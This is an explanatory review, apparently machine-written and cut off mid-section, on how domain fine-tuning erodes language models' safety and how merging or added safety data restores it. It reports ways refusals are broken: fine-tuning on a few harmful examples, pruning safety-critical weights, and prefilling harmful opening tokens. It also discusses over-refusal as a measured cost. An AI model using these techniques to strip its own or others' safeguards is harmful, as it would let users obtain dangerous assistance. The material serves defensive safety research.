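# Merging or brief safety training: two ways to restore safety after domain fine-tuning

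## How domain fine-tuning weakens safety, and how the loss is measured

Safety drift is the loss of safe behaviour that can occur when a developer further trains a safety-trained language model on data from one field, such as medicine, law, finance or code. The new model usually does its job better than the original, but it also complies with harmful requests that the original refused. Developers can use either of two inexpensive repairs: averaging the new model's weights with those of a safer model, or adding a small amount of safety training. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from open models of roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

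### Aligned models and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, several billion numbers in the models discussed here, determine the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text. This produces the pre-alignment base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow or decline instructions. They then train it on instructions with good answers and on human preferences between answers. The result is the aligned model, usually released under a name that includes "Instruct" or "Chat". For example, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat declines when a user asks how to break into someone's house.

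Supervised fine-tuning adapts the aligned model to a field. The developer supplies requests paired with desired answers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until those answers become more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the optimiser looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

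where uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it and aᵢ the desired answer. The sum runs over the domain examples and nothing else. A set of patient consultations contains no request for a bomb recipe, so no term in the sum grows when the model becomes more willing to supply one.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA adapter, which takes fewer resources to train, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices B and A, and the model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the width of the thin matrices and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it trains about 131,000. This limits how much the model can change, but it doesn't prevent the change from affecting whatever produces refusals.

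### The finding of 2023

Concern about harmless data goes back to the same study. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave each model 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. By comparison, training on ten deliberately harmful examples, costing under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8%. But the Alpaca runs on Llama used the officially recommended settings, and a developer with no bad intentions could easily have done the same. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

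Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with much less data. Full fine-tuning for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would see, because few people would deploy a model whose general ability had fallen so far. The same training cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, and training on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The LoRA runs are more worrying in practice, because a developer checking MMLU would have seen little sign of a problem. The rate of harmful answers was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, when the MMLU score was still 65.3.

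Screening the data for bad examples reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data. After full fine-tuning on those examples, the model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random ones.

### Why refusals break so easily

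Domain fine-tuning seems to weaken safety partly because refusal depends on the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, before alignment, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the aligned model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. Safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the opening tokens, and domain examples, which rarely open with a refusal, presumably push those probabilities back.

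The same researchers tested the idea with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of a response close to the aligned model's during fine-tuning. After training on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% without the penalty, and its summaries were almost as good. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but it does not explain why the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% on the same data without the penalty. Safety training can also affect tokens later in a response. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, averaged over three models.

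The other main explanation is that safety depends on a small part of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. A parallel search among the low-rank components of the weight matrices isolated about 2.5% of them. Removing such regions raised the rate of successful attacks from 0 to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact. Ordinary training could easily damage such small regions by accident. Yet freezing the critical weights during fine-tuning protected the models only against minor changes, which suggests that training can also weaken safety by changing other weights.

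Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has its own region in a model's weights. In five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the weights of the pre-alignment base model from those of the aligned model and found the directions that accounted for most of the difference. Several proposed defences treat these directions as the "safety subspace". The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. This reduced harmfulness, but maths accuracy also fell, and more steeply than when they removed random directions. The weight changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from useful training than with the reversal of alignment, even though harmful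 training and reversing alignment both make a model less safe.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because deleting a few weights may be enough to break refusal even if the directions in which training moves the weights contribute to both safety and usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues' result matters more to a developer who wants to repair a model. Some merging methods use a safety vector, a difference between two sets of weights that is supposed to represent safe behaviour, and others edit only a supposed safety subspace. To the extent that safety and usefulness share directions, these methods will reduce domain performance when they restore safety.

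A more recent account draws on both explanations. Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned model as if each were the last, and found that the signal for refusal still grew through the network but was overtaken by a signal for compliance. They also copied the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model converts its final state almost directly into the next token, so copying that state is close to copying the answer. In a simpler and more persuasive test, they gave an aligned Llama model 10,000 extra safety examples and then trained it on 100 Alpaca examples. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 59.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I'm sorry" reduced this to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a version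 with only 256 extra safety examples, the reduction was smaller, from 85.7% to 34.9%. If the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning in this way, a repair only has to make the model use it again.

Other possible explanations for the loss of safety have not been ruled out. The overview in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes models' tendency to revert towards what they learned in their much larger pre-training, and similarity between the fine-tuning and alignment data.

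### How much safety different models lose

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest controlled measurements in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing drift. They fine-tuned four aligned models on up to five kinds of harmless data, always using one pass over the data and a rank-16 LoRA adapter. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in that average in percentage points.

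| Aligned model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

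Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than their originals. Fine-tuning on maths had little effect on any model's refusal rate, while general instruction data lowered every model's rate by at least 26 points. The subject matter alone does not reliably predict the loss. After fine-tuning on code, Qwen3-4B lost 0.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 64.5 and refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest differences may be noise. Each is also an average over seven test sets, and for some models the results differed sharply between them.

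Even in medicine, fine-tuning does not always weaken safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), safety consistently improved in the UltraMedical models but deteriorated in three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

### What a repair must achieve

Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, and a lower rate is safer. A model can fail to refuse a request without answering it harmfully, so ASR is not simply the reverse of the refusal rate that Seth and colleagues report. When they asked one of their medical fine-tunes how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations.

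A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, must therefore be measured separately. The tests usually use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

Domain gain is the improvement that fine-tuning produces on the target task. The experiments on opening tokens by Qi and colleagues show how to measure how much of that gain remains after a safety measure is applied. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 25.5% to 41.7%, a gain of 16.2 points. With the penalty on the first tokens, the model reached 37.4%, so it kept 11.9 points, or nearly three quarters of the gain. The test has to measure what the developer wanted to improve. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient consultations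 and obtained a convincing clinical manner, but the model's score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 52.5% to 50.6%, so there was no gain on that test for a safety repair to preserve.

Domain gain is often easy to score because exam questions have answer keys and code either passes its tests or fails. Harmfulness and refusal require a judgement on every answer, which researchers automate. The simplest method, used by Wei and colleagues, searches for stock phrases of refusal and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. This method counts nonsense as harmful and can miss a refusal in unfamiliar wording, a real risk after training that changes a model's style. Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and asked for a score from 1 to 5;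 their headline rate counted only answers that scored 5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used a vote of three models to decide whether each answer was safe, and measured an agreement of 0.84 with human labels on a sample. Because judges differ this much, a gap of a few points between two papers means less than a comparison made under one judge.

The following test sets recur throughout the literature on repairs.

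| Test set | Contents | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful text requests, from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment | Refuse |
| AdvBench | 520 short harmful instructions | Refuse |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit | Refuse |
| DirectHarm | 400 plainly worded harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuned models often comply | Refuse |
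| OR-Bench | 655 toxic requests, and a "Hard" part with 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming | Refuse the toxic part, answer the Hard part |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful ones for contrast | Answer the harmless, refuse the harmful |

OR-Bench and XSTest can measure either safety or over-refusal, depending on which part a researcher uses. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used only unsafe questions from XSTest.

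Merging combines the weights of the finished domain fine-tune with those of a safer model by arithmetic, without further training. The other method, adding safety data, trains the model on examples of safe answers, which the developer either mixes into the domain data or uses in a short extra run on the finished model.

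## The case for merging with the original aligned model

A developer who fine-tunes an aligned model still has the original, which still makes the refusals that the fine-tuned model has lost. Merging uses the original's weights to restore them and needs no examples of safe behaviour. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for merging because companies rarely publish the data they used to align their models. A developer who wants safety examples therefore usually has to generate substitutes with another language model. Farn and colleagues expect these substitutes to be of lower quality and to risk pulling the model away from its original alignment. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

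The argument is stronger for someone who did not do the fine-tuning. Public repositories distribute thousands of LoRA adapters. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues point out in *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) that a person who downloads an adapter has neither the domain data nor any safety data. But the aligned model that the adapter modifies is often available from the same repository.

### Averaging two sets of weights

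The simplest merge is a weighted average of every weight in the two models. The merge weight λ is the share of the domain fine-tune:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned

The fine-tuned weights are the aligned weights plus the change Δθ that training made. Substituting θ_aligned + Δθ for θ_fine-tuned gives

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λ(θ_aligned + Δθ) = θ_aligned + λΔθ

The merge therefore keeps all of the aligned model and shrinks the fine-tuning update to a fraction λ of its size. The table shows the calculation for three weights with λ = 0.6.

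| Aligned | Fine-tuned | Change | 0.6 × change | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 0.56 |

With a LoRA adapter, the developer only has to multiply the scaling factor α/r by λ. Farn and colleagues used α = 16 and rank 8, which gives a scaling factor of 2. Merging at λ = 0.6 lowers it to 1.2.

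It isn't obvious that the average of two working models should itself work. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually ruins them, because units that do the same job end up in different positions. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and leaves those positions alone. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the resulting property as linear mode connectivity: along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss never rises much above that of the worse endpoint. They also give a bound for the midpoint. If L limits how sharply the loss can curve and both models are near stationary points, then

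loss(midpoint) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

A short fine-tuning run moves the weights only a little, so the right-hand side of the bound is small. This helps explain why averaging does not severely damage the model. But nobody has a useful value of L for a large language model, and we cannot use the bound to predict how safe or capable the merged model will be.

Safety might return before the domain gain disappears because refusal behaves more like a threshold. If the gain and the safety damage both changed in strict proportion to λ, a merge at 0.6 would keep 60% of each, which would achieve little. As an invented example, suppose that in the aligned model a refusing first token has a log-probability 4 units higher than a complying one, and that fine-tuning shifts this difference by 5 units. The complying token then leads by 1 unit. At λ = 0.6 the shift is roughly 3 units,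 so the refusing token still leads by 1. A domain skill may meanwhile survive most of the shrinkage, for example if training has made the correct answers much more probable than the alternatives. The threshold mechanism fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method, under the name WiSE-FT, for image classifiers that could label new kinds of image without further training. Fine-tuning made these classifiers more accurate on the target images but less reliable on images from other sources. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones improved reliability on the other images with little loss of accuracy on the target images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to language models, combining the varied answers of early training checkpoints with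 the accuracy of later ones. Like the images from other sources, harmful requests are inputs that the fine-tuning data do not cover, though neither paper studied safety.

### Choosing the merge weight

To choose λ, the developer sets aside some domain examples as validation data, builds a merged model for each candidate value, and scores each model on those examples. Farn and colleagues held back a tenth of each task's training data, tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best domain score, without taking safety into account.

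Measuring ASR at every value of λ as well gives a curve of safety against domain score, from the aligned model at λ = 0 to the domain fine-tune at λ = 1. If the curve were a straight line, each reduction in ASR would mean losing a proportionate share of the domain gain. The more it bends towards low ASR and high domain score, the less domain gain is lost for the same reduction. A developer can then set a maximum acceptable ASR and choose the λ with the highest domain score within that limit, using one set of harmful requests to choose and another to check the result.

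Two variants change how the models are combined. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω]θ_aligned + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω]θ_fine-tuned

where Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. After a short fine-tuning run Ω is tiny, and the two coefficients are almost exactly 1 − λ and λ. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share p of the entries in the update and divides the rest by 1 − p, which leaves the update unchanged on average. An ordinary merge follows. DARE's purpose is to reduce interference between the updates of several models, so it has less to offer when there is only one update.

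### Results on three models and four tasks

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning problems, patient–doctor conversations, code, and calls to software tools. They trained each combination of model and domain with three random seeds and averaged the results. They used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to assess the answers to AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table gives domain scores and HEx-PHI ASR for the linear merge. The medical and tool scores measure similarity to reference answers, here multiplied by 100.

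| Model and task | Domain score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | HEx-PHI ASR: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 | 1.22% | 12.41% | 6.38% |
| Llama, medical | 52.42 | 57.11 | 57.38 | 1.22% | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Llama, code | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 | 1.22% | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Llama, tools | 89.79 | 89.89 | 92.66 | 1.22% | 3.45% | 2.44% |
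| Gemma, reasoning | 28.98 | 39.16 | 40.07 | 0.00% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Gemma, medical | 51.51 | 52.54 | 52.43 | 0.00% | 1.92% | 1.21% |
| Gemma, code | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 | 0.00% | 5.76% | 3.03% |
| Gemma, tools | 72.80 | 88.02 | 87.93 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 | 9.09% | 17.88% | 12.32% |
| Qwen, medical | 52.71 | 57.51 | 57.21 | 9.09% | 12.42% | 11.11% |
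| Qwen, code | 85.89 | 88.06 | 89.37 | 9.09% | 7.98% | 7.88% |
| Qwen, tools | 93.57 | 93.69 | 94.89 | 9.09% | 8.08% | 9.39% |

Merging lowered HEx-PHI ASR in 10 of the 12 cases, and in nine the merged model had a higher domain score than the domain fine-tune. AdvBench ASR fell in 11 cases and stayed the same in one. For the medical Llama model, where fine-tuning had done the most damage, AdvBench ASR fell from 30.06% to 0.32%. These results are the best evidence for merging, because the developer gave up almost nothing to get them. But merging helped Llama much more than Qwen. Averaged over the four tasks, HEx-PHI ASR fell from 16.6% to 4.3% for Llama and from 11.6% to 10.2% for Qwen, whose aligned version already had an ASR of 9.1%.

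The variants mostly gave similar results, but on the medical Llama model HEx-PHI ASR was 4.06% after a linear merge, 23.41% with DARE and 24.26% with SLERP. SLERP is nearly equivalent to linear averaging for updates this small, so the gap between SLERP and the linear merge probably reflects different values of λ. SLERP's domain score was also about half a point higher, which would fit a larger λ. If so, choosing λ by domain score alone is risky, because a value that barely improves the score can bring back much of the harm.

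Merging also recovered other abilities. Fine-tuning, especially the reasoning and medical training, had made Llama worse at IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions about the form of its answer. The merged models scored close to the original. Merging reduced the average loss of safety at every size in further runs on Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion), but some HEx-PHI categories of request showed no improvement.

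Farn and colleagues compared merging against dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the trained weights towards zero. They left out safety mixing and brief safety re-tuning because merging needs no extra data and they wanted baselines that didn't either. But these baselines were weak. On the Llama reasoning task, dropout produced a HEx-PHI ASR of 35.96%, nearly three times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The study shows that merging works, but not whether it works better than adding safety data.

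The training runs were also short. The main results come from models trained for 500 steps of eight examples each, or 200 steps for the tool task, because domain scores were better then than after the full three passes. Longer training or full fine-tuning would move the weights further from the original, which makes averaging less reliable. The experiments didn't cover law or finance, or test prompts designed to trick the model into complying.

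### Safe LoRA: keeping the part of the update that fits alignment

Averaging shrinks every part of the update equally. Safe LoRA, the method of Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, changes only the layers in which the update seems to conflict with alignment. It has four steps, repeated for each weight matrix that has an adapter:

1. Subtract the weights of the pre-alignment base model from those of the aligned model. The result, V = W_aligned − W_base, is the alignment matrix, a layer-by-layer safety vector.
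2. Build a projection matrix from it, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying by Ĉ keeps whatever lies in the directions that V spans and removes the rest.
3. Project the fine-tuning update ΔW and compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW. For an exact projection, this equals the fraction of the update's length that survives.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with its projected version. Otherwise leave it alone.

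Suppose that alignment changed the weights only along the first of two directions and that the fine-tuning update is (0.30, 0.95). Its projection onto the alignment direction is (0.30, 0), and the cosine between the two is about 0.30. If τ = 0.35, the cosine is below the threshold, so Safe LoRA discards the update's second component. An update of (0.60, 0.80) has a cosine of 0.60, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged.

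If V is square and has full rank, the matrix Ĉ in step 2 is the identity, so the projection leaves the update unchanged. The main experiments used a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 for the exact version, and gave slightly better results. But C is not a true projection. It multiplies each principal direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ measures how far alignment moved the weights in that direction, so it can shrink an update as well as change its direction. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly in the same way as averaging.

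One experiment fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR to 95.76%, and then applied the method to every adapted layer. ASR returned to its original 3.03%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. The repaired model was hard to tell apart from the original. That is a good outcome when all the training data are harmful, but it is little evidence of whether the method preserves a useful skill.

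The runs on harmless data are more informative. Ordinary LoRA training on 1,000 dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 3.03% to 9.70%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 3.94%, and the summary score rose slightly, from 49.57% to 50.96%. For training on the Alpaca instructions, Safe LoRA cut ASR from 86.67% to 6.67%. It helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct much less. ASR fell only from 7.27% to 6.97%, and the summary score dropped from 49.04% to 47.64%. Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of Llama 3's layers, compared with 11% for Llama 2, and attribute the difference to Llama 3's weaker alignment. All these ASR figures come from searching responses for stock refusal phrases, which is a crude measure of harm.

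Safe LoRA also needs the pre-alignment base model, which developers do not always publish. Hsu and colleagues found that a copy of the aligned model trained on a few harmful examples could replace the base model with nearly the same results. But making that copy requires harmful data and another training run, which removes much of the method's appeal.

Independent tests have been less favourable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested Safe LoRA on two Llama and two Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four tasks with checkable answers. They compared the most accurate model from ordinary LoRA training with the most accurate from Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA produced less harm in 11 of the 16 cases, but it also had lower accuracy in 11.

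Results depended heavily on which Safe LoRA checkpoint was chosen. On school maths, ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 45.94% to 68.46%, and the trained model gave harmful answers to 6.93% of unsafe requests. The most accurate Safe LoRA model kept nearly all of that gain, at 67.78% accuracy, and more than halved the harmful answers, to 3.18%. The safest one lowered harmful answers by less than one further point, to 2.50%, but lost more than four fifths of the accuracy gain, falling to 49.73%. On science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of Qwen3-8B was both less accurate and more harmful than the ordinarily trained one. Some of the largest apparent safety improvements came after training on multiple-choice questions, where models answered safety prompts with single letters that the automatic judge often misread as harmful.

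Seth and colleagues report a better result for Llama-3.1-8B after maths training. Safe LoRA increased the refusal rate and raised maths accuracy 8.9 points above the unrepaired model's, matching the gain from a safety-constrained retraining method. But maths training had barely weakened this model's refusals.

### Safety Direction Adapter: strengthening one direction

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use the aligned model in another way. They assume that a developer has downloaded someone else's fine-tune and knows only which aligned model it came from. They run harmful and harmless prompts through that aligned model, record its internal state just before it begins to answer, and subtract the average harmless state from the average harmful one. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v for each layer. They then change the fine-tune's weights by

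ΔW = s · v(vᵀW)

where s sets the strength. The new matrix is (I + s·vvᵀ)W, so whatever the layer was already writing along v becomes stronger by a fraction s, and everything else stays the same. With s = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, the increase is 20%. The patch can only amplify a signal that is still there, which fits the finding of Guo and colleagues that the signal for refusal can survive fine-tuning. The developer can store the patch as a small adapter and use it on any fine-tune of the same aligned model.

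The method needs data but no training. The version below used roughly 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, without model answers. Han and Takahashi tested it on public fine-tunes from four model families and scored each from 0 to 100 on four measures. The table gives the average change after patching. Higher scores are better on every measure, so a fall in the over-refusal column means the models refused more harmless requests.

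| Aligned model (fine-tunes) | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch made every model family safer on average, but it also made every family refuse more harmless requests. At 27 billion parameters, well above the size in most of this research, the side effects outweighed the benefit on the combined score. The averages also hide the fact that three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes had lower combined scores after patching. These drops were partly due to the choice of harmless prompts. When Han and Takahashi replaced their test-like harmless prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, one of the three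 gained 0.5 points instead of losing 1.8.

These figures look more precise than they are. The prompts used to define the directions came from the same collections as the test prompts, although no prompt appeared in both. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. On the small models, whether safety appeared to rise or fall could depend on which single judge was used. The patch was also no better overall than RESTA, which adds a reusable safety vector. Both raised the average for the Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes by 2.3 points.

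### Objections and replies

Merging can restore only the safety the aligned model had. If that model is weak, the merged model will usually be weak too, as the Qwen2.5 results show. Farn and colleagues acknowledge that the merged model may inherit the original's biases and unsafe behaviour. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the aligned Qwen3-4B answered 27.01% of unsafe requests harmfully, but only 8.46% after ordinary training on school maths, so averaging the two models would probably even make the fine-tuned one less safe.

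Defenders of merging can answer that a repair only has to undo the damage, and that a developer who needs a safer model should start from a safer one. A repaired model can also score higher than the original. With the Safety Direction Adapter, the patched Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes averaged 59.3 on harmful requests, above the aligned model's 55.8. But that method amplifies a direction instead of averaging weights, and it made the fine-tunes refuse more harmless requests.

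Another objection is that a single λ shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. The threshold argument is one reply, but a stronger one is that merging improved the domain score in the nine cases, which shows that the trade-off is often not proportional, at least after short LoRA training. Still, the merges that Farn and colleagues selected left Llama's HEx-PHI ASR at two to five times its original level. Lowering the ASR further would require a smaller λ, which must eventually reduce the domain gain, since that gain is zero when λ is zero. Methods such as SafeMERGE try to avoid this by merging only some layers.

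One objection to choosing layers or directions is that Ponkshe and colleagues found no part of the weights that served safety alone. In an experiment that closely resembles Safe LoRA, they fine-tuned aligned models separately on maths and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of the alignment change. Compared with keeping random directions, this made the maths models better at maths and the harmful models more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever its content. The result held layer by layer, which makes it less likely that Safe LoRA can find a few layers where safety and general ability are separate. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) also gives a reason to expect overlap, which is that a model must understand a harmful request to refuse it, and understanding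 is a general ability.

This objection does not apply to plain averaging, which does not try to identify the weights responsible for safety. Seth and colleagues argue more generally that the more narrowly a repair targets particular weights, the more it depends on having identified the right ones.

Defenders of targeted methods reply that Ponkshe and colleagues examined the wrong directions. The difference between an aligned model and its base contains everything the model learned in alignment, including how to hold a conversation, so its largest directions may not be the ones that matter for refusal. Comparing a model's responses to harmful and harmless prompts isolates refusal more directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which inserts the aligned model's refusal direction into the fine-tune's weights,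 and reports that such directions carry over between fine-tunes of the same model. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studied vectors that change a model's behaviour while it runs. Removing a single refusal-related direction from these vectors reduced their harm to safety and largely kept their intended effect, while removing four or eight damaged that effect. If this also holds for weights, safety may be separable in one well-chosen direction but entangled in the larger subspaces Ponkshe and colleagues examined.

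*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) makes a theoretical version of the argument, claiming that safety is easier to isolate after a sparse autoencoder has separated concepts that share the same directions in a model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks that state into many simpler features. The proof assumes that internal states are sparse mixtures of such concepts.

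The most striking evidence for merging comes from GuardSpace, a method that acts during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes how it uses a projection to restrict the adapter to changes that barely affect the model's internal response to harmful prompts. The restriction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 52.0% to 3.6%, while task accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 28.0%. This suggests that a projection can protect safety with little loss of accuracy when 200 to 300 harmful prompts define it. The result is weaker evidence for Safe LoRA, which has to find the right directions from the weights alone.

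The same doubt applies, less severely, to methods that reuse one refusal direction. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal direction of each fine-tune with that of its aligned model. Among the Llama-3.2-1B models, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, a perfect match. But a low similarity did not mean the patch would fail. One such fine-tune gained 6.5 points on the combined score, while a Qwen model with a similarity near 1 gained 0.1. A developer therefore has to test the patched model to know whether the repair worked.

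## The case for adding a small amount of safety data

Domain fine-tuning weakens refusals partly because its training objective does not reward them. Adding safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers, changes the objective so that it also rewards safe answers. Merging has no such objective, so the developer finds out only after merging whether the refusals have returned.

Training on safety examples can also make a model safer than the aligned model it started from, which plain averaging usually can't do. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 safety examples and no domain data, and the model's rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm fell from 14.2% to 5.8%.

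The developer also decides which behaviour to teach. A hospital can include requests about stealing controlled drugs, with the answers it wants its staff to see. An investment firm can leave out refusals to give financial advice, because its model is meant to give that advice.

Several public safety datasets now exist, which weakens Farn and colleagues' objection that developers lack good safety data. These datasets are also cheap to improve. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write refusals for about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset, for about $0.70 per version. Models trained with these refusals had a lower ASR than models trained with the dataset's own safe answers.

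### One training run or two

In safety mixing, the model learns the domain and safety examples together. The objective gains a second sum:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ) + Σⱼ −log p(rⱼ | hⱼ)

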